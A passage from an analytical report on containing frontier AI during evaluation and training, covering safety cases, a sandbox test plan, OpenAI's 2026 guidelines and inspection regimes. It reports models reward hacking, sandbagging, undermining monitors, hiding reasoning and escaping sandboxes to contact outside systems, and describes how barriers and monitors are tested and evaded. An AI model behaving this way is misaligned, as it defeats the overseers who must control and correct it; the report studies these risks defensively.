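*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), for *d* in Rel(*D*).

An unclear grade counts as "absent". In one of the paper's examples, an agent performs well with simulated websites and tools. The logs are good and other researchers can repeat the runs, but there is no evidence about containment when the agent uses real accounts, so the claim that it can use them safely is graded "absent". The developer may claim only that the agent completed its tasks with the simulated tools.

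This is a sensible way to limit overclaiming, though it depends on reviewers choosing the right dimensions and grading them honestly. Singh and colleagues make clear that it also gives no probability of safety. A laboratory with strong grades in every dimension still would not know whether its barrier fails once in 1,000 runs or once in a million.

### A test plan for the running example

The plan below is for the evaluation that must not affect outside systems. It tests the requirement that no connection reaches a machine that isn't on the approved list, even if an attacker controls any one internal service. The plan assumes the evaluation network has five such services, and its figures are again illustrative.

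1. **Fix the design.** Staff record every setting and software version. A script then builds the network from that record, so that each run starts with a fresh copy.
2. **Test the recorder.** An outside team places 300 harmless signals on the outgoing cable at random times. The recorder must register all of them, which gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.
3. **Attack the barrier.** Human testers and the strongest available models, including a checkpoint of the model due for evaluation, attack isolated copies of the network. They have all the code and documents, and they control the sandbox from the start. On each of five copies they also control a different service for two weeks. Dummy machines stand in for the outside world, so a successful attack harms nobody.
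4. **Test the attackers.** On further copies, staff who take no part in the attacks plant 20 flaws of varying difficulty. The attackers must find them all.
5. **Perform ordinary runs.** The model completes 3,000 evaluation runs of normal length on the real equipment, and staff wipe all storage between runs.
6. **Stop at any failure.** If the recorder registers one forbidden connection, the barrier has failed. Staff repair it, and the attacks and runs begin again.
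7. **Set an expiry.** The result lapses when anyone changes the settings, adds a tool or wants to evaluate a model that scores higher than the attackers did.

Rebuilding the network before each run lets the 3,000 runs sample different build mistakes instead of all sharing the same one. It doesn't help with errors in the recorded design, because every copy would contain them. The attackers have to find those errors, so they receive the documents. They work on all five copies at the same time because attacking them in sequence would take ten weeks, more than half of a four-month doubling.

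If the barrier passes, the strongest claim the laboratory could make is roughly this:

> We are 95% confident that, with these settings and with this model behaving as it did in the test, fewer than 1 run in 1,000 makes a forbidden connection. Attackers who had full documentation and controlled any one service for two weeks found no way to escape, and they found all 20 flaws we had planted.

The second sentence contains no probability, and the laboratory shouldn't invent one. The first sentence's figure is 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the required one in a million. That figure also depends on the model not recognizing the runs as tests. If the model recognized 90% of them, the figure would be 1 in 100.

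The laboratory could extend the runs for a month and improve the limit to about 1 in 3,700, but by then it would probably have a new model to test. Any stronger claim has to rest on what engineers know about the design, such as which cables it lacks and what they have proved about the gateway.

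## Writing the safety argument

A laboratory with a test report and a proof about its gateway still has to decide whether the evaluation may go ahead. The safety case has to show from this evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

The conclusion of a safety argument is called the claim. The author divides it into sub-claims that together imply it, then supports each one with evidence such as a proof or a test result. An assumption is a statement that the argument depends on but the author gives no evidence for. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as a false sub-claim or evidence that is weaker than it looks.

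*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the claim at the top and lines leading down through sub-claims to the evidence. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

Laying out the steps makes a missing one easier to see. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published AI example that links evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. For example, a model's failure on 40 hacking tasks would support that claim only if the tasks were hard enough and the model performed as well as it could, so the safety argument must include reasons to believe both.

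### A small case for one evaluation

The writer of a safety argument first has to define the system and the setting in which it will operate. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, warns that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one drawn too widely makes the designer responsible for risks that nobody on the team can control. For the evaluation that must not affect outside systems, the boundary encloses the sandbox, the internal services, the gateway and the room. The setting is one model, one recorded network configuration and a two-week period.

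The claim is then:

> During this evaluation, the model cannot change any machine outside the evaluation network, except those on the approved list.

Three sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Data can leave the network only through the gateway | Staff who did not build the room inspected its cables, drives and radio signals | Nobody adds a route after the inspection |
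| The gateway sends data only to approved machines, even if an attacker controls one internal service | A machine-checked proof, and two weeks of attacks that got nothing through | The processor works, and the installed program is the one in the proof |
| No approved machine passes the model's output to another machine | The list has one entry, a terminal that displays plain text and has no other connection | Staff do not carry the output elsewhere |

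To change an outside machine, the model has to get data out of the network. The data can leave only through the gateway, can reach only the terminal, and cannot go beyond it. If all three sub-claims are true, the model cannot change an outside machine, and the author does not have to predict what the model would try.

Suppose the author sees a 1% chance that the sub-claim about routes is false, 1% for the gateway and 3% for the terminal. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 5%, however the doubts are related. These doubts add up because a single false sub-claim ruins the argument, whereas the failure probabilities of independent barriers multiply because a breach needs all of them to fail. If a sub-claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model can't escape, though the model may still be contained. Even so, no inspection of cables could bring the total anywhere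 near one in a million. If the requirement is that strict, the author should state the shortfall in the case so that whoever approves the evaluation can see it.

One possible defeater is that a technician plugs a maintenance laptop into the network three days after the inspection. The inspectors' report was accurate, but it is now out of date. The laboratory can respond by sealing the spare sockets, repeating the inspection and running a harmless program that keeps trying to reach the internet. The claim still stands, but a little doubt remains because the program might not try the laptop's route.

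A researcher who copies a program from the terminal and runs it on an office computer does more damage to the argument, because the model has changed an outside machine even though every barrier worked as designed. The laboratory can ban the practice, but it can't guarantee that the model's answers will never persuade someone to break the ban. More evidence about the gateway wouldn't help, so the author has to narrow the claim to effects that don't pass through a person and list the rest as residual risk. Feakins and colleagues explain that in established practice a "risk owner" decides whether to accept such a risk or spend more on reducing it.

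### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump whose safety valve the day shift had removed for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded. The platform's fire walls could withstand a fire but not an explosion. Pipelines from other platforms then burst and fed the fire, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, published his report in November 1990. The platform's permit system should have warned the night shift about the missing valve, but staff had not been following it strictly. A government inspector had visited the month before the disaster, but Cullen judged such inspections too superficial to reveal much about how the company managed safety.

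He recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified the platform's major hazards and controlled them, and that people could take refuge and escape. The case was meant mainly to assure the company itself that its platform was safe, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992.

This shifted the burden of proof to operators, who now needed an acceptable safety argument to run a platform. Under the old system, a platform could keep operating until an inspector found something wrong with it. AI developers have mostly worked under something like that old system, with outsiders discovering problems after the fact, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

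### Nimrod XV230

A safety case can also make things worse. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss, concluded in October 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

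The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, which should have caught this kind of hazard. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

He also found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge without enough supervision, didn't work closely enough with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and signed off the result. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports.

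Some evidence supported the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway. Thirty years of flying rules out a fault that causes frequent crashes, but it can't rule out one that rarely causes them, for the same reason that 3,000 clean evaluation runs can't support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. A team whose sandbox had held for a year could easily make the same mistake.

Haddon-Cave criticized safety cases more generally as long, obscure documents that companies outsourced to consultants and then put on a shelf. He wanted them to be short and written by the people who ran the system. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", presumably because someone asked to describe risks will look harder for them than someone asked to argue for safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases,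 but an influential 2024 paper on AI safety cases by Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggests reviewing the two together.

A safety engineer might reply that the suggestion is worth keeping wherever it came from, because it gives someone the job of finding defeaters. If someone on the Nimrod project had been given that job, the open hazards would have been hard to overlook.

### How AI developers took up the idea

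*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, whether internally or to the public. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

In the same year Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level for highly capable models in the company's safety policy. The sketches concern a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. Its developers also can't rule out that it could deliberately underperform on tests or undermine the systems that monitor it, so a safety case for it can't take its test results at face value.

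The UK's AI Security Institute then wrote templates for arguing particular claims, such as that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. These were all exercises, and none had to justify a decision about a real training run.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* eight days after one of its models in training contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and its guidelines as a first step. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal or public use of a finished model.

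On alignment, the guidelines aim to stop training from rewarding bad behaviour. Models sometimes earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of completing it, and the reward teaches them to do so again. OpenAI recommends that AI agents and people check the training data for such flaws, and that developers adjust the automated graders to penalize models that exploit them. On containment, besides its advice on attacking sandboxes, OpenAI recommends that developers save agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can alter them before an investigation.

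According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants live monitoring with high recall, so that it catches a large share of real violations. An urgent alert would go to someone on call, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time.

In the approval process the same report describes, the safety case goes to several senior people, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. Developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its influence.

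The table applies this report's definition of an acceptance criterion to the main items as The Indian Express and IT之家 describe them.

| Area | What OpenAI recommends | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Remove exploitable flaws from training data and tune the graders | None |
| Alignment | Track whether models recognize tests, and stop the work at a threshold | Incomplete, because the threshold has no value |
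| Alignment | Hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders | Yes, since a grader either receives it or doesn't |
| Containment | Attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure and every service the model could touch | None |
| Containment | Keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter | Yes, since a tester can try to alter one |
| Monitoring | Use a live monitor with high recall | Incomplete, because "high" has no value |
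| Monitoring | Pause the run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Incomplete, because the deadline has no value |
| Approval | Let each senior reviewer veto the run | Yes, since the approval record shows any veto |

The three complete criteria are all yes-or-no checks. They are useful, and an inspector could start using them now, but a run could pass all three even if the model was connected to the internet.

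The incomplete arguments would be easy to finish. To test the monitor's recall, a developer could plant 300 violations of known types and require the monitor to catch them all, the same test as for the recorder on the outgoing cable. For the automatic pause, the developer also needs evidence that the mechanism works, because the failure of an automatic stop on September 20 is a defeater for any safety case that relies on one. Regular drills would be the obvious way to get that evidence.

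### Dissent and near misses

The guidelines also provide for dissent through what Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, lists as "pre-mortems". In a pre-mortem, someone imagines that the project has already failed and explains how. This is a search for defeaters, and it could be the most valuable item on the list. It works best if the writer is outside the team that wrote the case, because people are rarely eager to refute their own argument. An inspector could check that the dissent exists and that the team answered each point in writing.

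A dissenter also has to feel free to be blunt. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious stake in the dispute, and Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information with outside collaborators. But if employees do believe that candour is risky, a file full of mild dissents will be very weak evidence about the quality of the safety case.

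Mowshowitz would also give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto, and he finds a gap in how OpenAI classifies incidents. He wants an incident to count as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a barrier stops it or the model gives up. If only successful escapes count, a barrier that stops 500 serious attempts looks the same in the records as one that nobody has tested. Tying performance reviews to safety gives leaders a reason to take incidents seriously, but also a reason to prefer a narrow definition of an incident. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary that cites Axios, reports that tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the definition will determine which incidents get attention.

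### No published case yet

By November 18, OpenAI was listing safety cases among its new processes and requiring a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. It also required an approved safety case for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent. Safety cases therefore exist in some form, but OpenAI does not appear to have released a completed one, or a summary of one, by the end of November.

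The closest thing in public is a set of claims that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, agreed to assess. thezvi lists them:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

This looks much more like a safety case than a list of safeguards does, because evidence could disprove each statement. It also shows how the sub-claims depend on one another. If a model can hide the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record in tests and internal use may mean only that nobody noticed the subversion. The claim about detection therefore needs the strongest evidence. But Apollo's claims are about the model's conduct, and an inspector could not use them to determine whether the model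 could get out of its sandbox.

Three days before the guidelines were published, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that people were discussing audits even though companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but she points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

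### Do AI safety cases borrow the method or only the name?

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have kept the term "safety case" and dropped much of the practice behind it. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for finished models, arguing that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In most industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its designers made over many years. Testing it matters, but nobody would accept a lack of failures so far as the whole argument for its safety.

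OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because they apply during training. But they leave out pre-training and deployment, and Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a case into stages such as a "pretraining safety case". The stages affect one another. If a working password gets into the pre-training data, the model can use it to get past a barrier months later, and nobody would have a reason to look for it if the case began with reinforcement learning.

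They also argue that developers who adopt only the safety case document can't claim the method's record in nuclear power and aviation, which researchers cite to justify AI safety cases. That record comes from the whole practice, including hazard logs, risk owners and constant revision. This seems right as far as it goes, but the record also includes the failure of the Nimrod safety case, in an industry that had all of these practices.

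The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt is skeptical of the safety case format itself. He thinks writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case requires gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and they call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". They are right about good safety cases, but Greenblatt is worried about what happens when a company writes one under commercial pressure, and Haddon-Cave's findings support that worry.

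Established practice doesn't always supply a number either. British regulators ask for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that an operator may stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues argue that if even a tiny chance of human extinction counts as an infinite risk, no cost is ever disproportionate. Ordinary containment has the opposite problem, because a developer can easily call a precaution impracticable. OpenAI took its frontier training offline within 11 days once it had stopped the runs, which suggests that practicability depends a good deal on how badly a company wants to resume. The worked example from Feakins and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no probability attached.

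### Understanding the system, and listing what could go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter requirement, that engineers must understand how a critical component's internal design produces its behaviour. This isn't yet feasible for AI, so a safety case that relies on the model behaving well can't meet the standard for aircraft software, however well organized its evidence is. The small case above avoids this problem because none of its sub-claims is about the model. Its critical component is the gateway, which people can understand completely.

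Once a model leaves the sandbox, its developer has to base the safety argument on the model's behaviour and on monitors that are themselves AI. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, argues that engineers who apply their usual methods to a highly capable AI quickly run into unsolved scientific problems. He identifies these problems with agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. He also notes that safety assurance usually deals with harm from intended use, not from an adversary. A containment case has to treat the contained system as a possible adversary, so writing one also requires methods from computer security. Feakins and colleagues caution that safety cases and security cases have historically belonged to separate fields, and that combining them is harder than it sounds.

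OpenAI responds to comparisons with aviation and nuclear power by arguing that each new level of AI capability brings "emergent complexity", so a stronger model may behave in ways that no test of its predecessor revealed. OpenAI has evidence for this, including the long-running model whose failures its existing evaluations missed. This is a good reason for a safety case, like a test result, to expire when a stronger model arrives. But it doesn't justify leaving numbers out of the parts that engineers control, such as the deadline for acknowledging an alert, which emergent complexity doesn't affect.

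Emergent behaviour also strengthens Mowshowitz's objection. The guidelines call for a complete account of residual risks, and he worries about the "enumeration pattern", in which developers list the ways things could go wrong and address each in turn. That argument depends on the list being complete, and a model cleverer than the developers may find a way they missed. He calls the full guidelines a good aspirational list, but says that carrying out every item still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

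A barrier reduces this problem because its designers have to list the routes out of the network rather than the model's possible plans. The list of routes can also be incomplete, as OpenAI found when models in unconnected virtual machines exchanged secrets.

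## What independent inspection would involve

People who have listed the routes out of their own network will have trouble finding any they missed. An outside inspector might find them, but would need a standard to inspect against, enough access to look, and some power to act on the result. Two older regimes, nuclear reactor licensing in the United States and the certification of computer security products, already have detailed arrangements for this.

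### How the NRC checks a new reactor

Under the older US procedure, a power company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Disputes about the design could start again after the company had spent billions of dollars on construction. In 1989 the NRC added another procedure, Part 52 of its regulations, under which a company can get a combined licence before it builds. In exchange, the company and the NRC have to agree in advance how they will tell whether the finished plant matches the approved design.

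They do this with a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. Each item pairs a commitment about the design with a way to check it and a result that counts as success. One containment item for the reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia reads, slightly shortened:

| Design commitment | Inspection, test or analysis | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The containment provides a barrier against the release of fission products to the atmosphere | A containment integrated leak rate test | The leakage rate is less than *L*ₐ |

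*L*ₐ is the highest rate at which the building may leak at the peak pressure engineers calculate for an accident. For this design, it is 0.1% of the building's air per day. The first column alone would be a containment principle, much like those AI developers publish. The other two columns let an inspector find that the company has not kept its commitment.

Southern Nuclear, the company responsible for Vogtle Unit 3, sent the NRC a notice as it completed each item. NRC staff reviewed the notices and inspected a selection of the work. If later work undid a result, for instance because somebody replaced a tested valve, the company had to fix the problem and tell the NRC. On August 3, 2022, more than ten years after issuing the licence, the NRC found that Southern Nuclear had met all 398 items on the final list, and the company could load fuel.

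The company's notices would have been weak evidence if nobody had checked the work they described. In 2021, NRC inspectors found that Southern Nuclear had not properly separated some of the electrical cables for safety equipment. Without proper separation, one fire or fault could disable several systems. Common-cause problems like this are hard to see from a document.

Some Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work full time at nuclear plants. A federal rule gives them the same immediate access as regular employees and bars staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this rule, along with similar ones for banks and meat plants, as precedents for letting outsiders work inside AI companies.

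ITAAC are a form of verification. A plant could pass all 398 items even if its approved design had overlooked a tsunami.

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. North American and European governments developed them in the 1990s to replace separate national schemes, including the Orange Book. The manufacturer first writes a security target, which identifies the exact product, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and the functions that protect it. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this target. A national certification body then checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

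Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, determine how much work the evaluators do. At EAL1 they test whether the security functions behave as documented. By EAL4 they also study the design and read source code, and at EAL7 the manufacturer must supply a formal proof about the design. A higher level means the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but it does not mean the product resists attack better. For example, a firewall could in principle earn EAL7 even if its manufacturer claimed only that it blocks a single address.

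Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. Its security target followed a standard profile that assumed users were not hostile, and covered only casual or accidental attempts to breach its protections. Even if the evaluators did everything correctly, a buyer who expected a defence against determined attackers had misunderstood the certificate. An equivalent security target for an AI sandbox would assume that the model never seriously tries to escape.

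The certificate also applied only to Windows 2000 with a particular service pack and one further patch. Anyone who installed the next security update was running an uncertified product, so owners had to choose between a current system and a certified one. The certificate was this narrow because evaluators have evidence only about the parts and arrangement they examined, and changing one setting can open a route that used to be closed. Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer therefore analyses what a change affects, and the certification body either extends the certificate or, if the change is major, requires a new evaluation.

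### An inspection of the running example

An inspection of the evaluation that must not affect outside systems could borrow from both regimes. The laboratory and the inspectors would agree on acceptance criteria beforehand, as at Vogtle, and write down the threat and the exact configuration, as in a security target. The requirement is that no connection reaches a machine that isn't on the approved list, even if an attacker controls any one internal service. The table gives an illustrative protocol.

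| Stage | What the inspectors do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Demand the requirement, network diagram, recorded settings, proof, test report, safety case and incident log | An assumption that nobody has the job of checking |
| Live configuration | Read the settings from the running equipment with their own software, and trace every cable | Any difference from the record |
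| Witnessed tests | Pick an internal service without notice, watch testers attack from it, and trigger the automatic stop | A forbidden connection, a recorder that misses a planted signal, or a late stop |
| Interviews | Talk privately to technicians, researchers and on-call staff | A route, workaround or incident missing from the documents |
| Power to stop | Order the runs to halt after any failure, and decide when they may resume | A run that continues after the order |
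| Re-inspection | Repeat the stages that a change affects | An unreported change |

Reading the live configuration is the stage of inspection that might have prevented the most trouble in 2026. Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's failure of September 20 involved settings that did not match the plan. An inspector could compare the equipment with each barrier that OpenAI lists. The inspector has to start from the equipment because a laboratory that misunderstands its own network will describe it wrongly without meaning to.

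This stage would not have caught the July failure, because the package store was part of OpenAI's plan. The inspectors could have caught it only by asking who had checked that the store could do nothing but deliver packages, or by choosing the store as the service for the witnessed attack. Inspectors need to choose that service themselves, because the laboratory would naturally offer the one it had tested most.

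Interviews matter because staff often know things that never reach a report. The OpenAI staff who noticed agents communicating in May are one example. On Piper Alpha, the written permit system was sound, but a night-shift worker could have told an inspector that colleagues did not follow it strictly.

A visit also shows only the state of the system that day. If the settings are wrong on one day in ten, a single unannounced visit has a 10% chance of catching this, and inspectors would need 29 visits on random days for a 95% chance, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. It would be much cheaper to install software that compares the live settings with the record every few minutes and reports any difference directly to the inspectors. They would then have to inspect that software too, but it is small and rarely changes.

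Researchers can change anything inside the sandbox without affecting the result of the inspection, because the requirement already assumes that the model controls the sandbox. This answers the objection researchers will raise that re-inspection after every change would never end. If they change an internal service, the inspectors repeat the attack from that service. The inspectors repeat the whole inspection only if the gateway, the approved list or the cables change. A more capable model requires new attacks by attackers at least as capable as the model, even if the equipment hasn't changed. Because changes outside the sandbox require re-inspection, the laboratory has a good reason to put as little as possible there.

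An inspector, unlike a consultant, has the power to stop work. OpenAI's own staff needed about two and a half hours to cancel the September 20 run by hand, and inspectors who first had to persuade an executive would presumably take longer.

### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Nobody has carried out an inspection like this at an AI developer, but outside evaluators have begun to work inside these companies. Charnock and colleagues call this an "embedded assessment", in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee. They date the first one to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

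After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. As a result, they could say far more about what the agents in the incident did than about how OpenAI had configured its barriers. This was a reasonable way to investigate an incident in a hurry, but a containment inspector would need the infrastructure data first.

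In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic promised to make the arrangement permanent. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to go first, with its AI business Faculty leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says the evaluators may observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. This access is much broader than any METR had in March.

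The trouble is that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition. Its staff may be scrupulous, but a reader can't tell whether a favourable report reflects the quality of the barrier or Accenture's interest in keeping a valuable customer. In October, Aswad (2026) also questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

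Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. Even an unpaid inspector may share control of its report with the developer. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms for inspection that would remove much of the doubt. Evaluators would have the same access as staff who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any other request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings. Serious problems would go to the company's board and, if that failed, eventually to a government body. The proposal addresses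 containment fairly directly, because one of the three subjects evaluators must cover is whether internal agents can get around their restrictions. However, it doesn't give evaluators the power to halt a run.

### A standards body of the industry's own

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to create an organization that would set common standards. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

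ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the proposed body would set practical benchmarks for its founders' public safety commitments. This is arguably the most useful thing anyone could do with those commitments, since most have no acceptance criterion. The founders have not decided whether the body would also assess models itself. Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination and says each company should answer for its own products.

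The founders' model is FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers to join, it can fine them or bar them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A voluntary authority with no government supervisor would be private like FINRA but lack the features that make brokers take it seriously, and a developer that disliked an inspection could leave.

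### Laws, proposals and an accord

Some governments have begun to require inspection. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The law's requirements include publishing a safety framework, which each developer writes itself. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had met this requirement even if its framework set no limit on leakage. A year is also a long time between audits, since the length of task that models can complete may grow eightfold in that time.

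California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but doesn't require an independent audit. A separate measure, Assembly Bill 1405, would create a state registry of AI auditors. As drafted in 2025, it would have auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report an auditor's misconduct. This could help developers find honest auditors or help the public learn about dishonest ones, but it wouldn't require any inspections. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

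The European Commission has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The accompanying Code of Practice asks its signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the Code and California's law, so a European inspector would probably ask for it first. It is less clear how far these powers extend to research models, such as the one mainly responsible for the July attack, when they are held in an American data centre and no European customer has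 used them.

In the White House accord of September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to measures that include internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes these measures as largely voluntary, and President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organizations objected that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

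The proposal closest to reactor inspection is a short paper from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level, modelled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards, with full access to facilities and models. The paper names no author or sponsor, and it doesn't specify whether an examiner who found a safeguard that wasn't working could order the company to stop.

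| Arrangement | Who inspects | Against what standard | With what access | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | METR and Redwood Research | None agreed beforehand | Six days on site, without the model or direct infrastructure data | To publish findings |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Accenture first | Anthropic's stated safety practices | Comparable to an employee's | Not settled |
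| Planned industry body | Possibly the body itself | Benchmarks for its founders' commitments | Not settled | None in law |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | The law, including its duty to publish a framework | What an annual compliance audit needs | To judge compliance |
| California's registry | Auditors who enrol | None of its own | What the client grants | None over developers |
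| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | The Act, with the Code as a guide | Documents, and the model or its source code | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | Safety, broadly | What the company grants | None in law |
| November framework | Federal examiners | A government hazard scale | Full, to facilities and models | Unclear |

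None of the standards in the third column yet includes a measured limit on what may cross a sandbox's boundary.

Bills in Congress would add some of the missing powers. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system judged capable of catastrophic harm, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*. That power suits an emergency, but an inspector who finds an unrecorded cable needs a more limited power that takes effect the same day.

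Other countries are at an earlier stage. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British regulation that include statutory access to models, independent verification, enforceable containment and a power to stop. Australia plans a regulator that could enforce independent evaluation with significant penalties, but the government has not yet published draft legislation, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to allow some independent testing under a declaration called the Paris call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the declaration.

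### Secrecy, cost and delay

Developers worry that inspectors will see valuable secrets, sometimes by accident. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also point out that a developer can protect sensitive systems better when outsiders work in its own building than when it gives them access from elsewhere.

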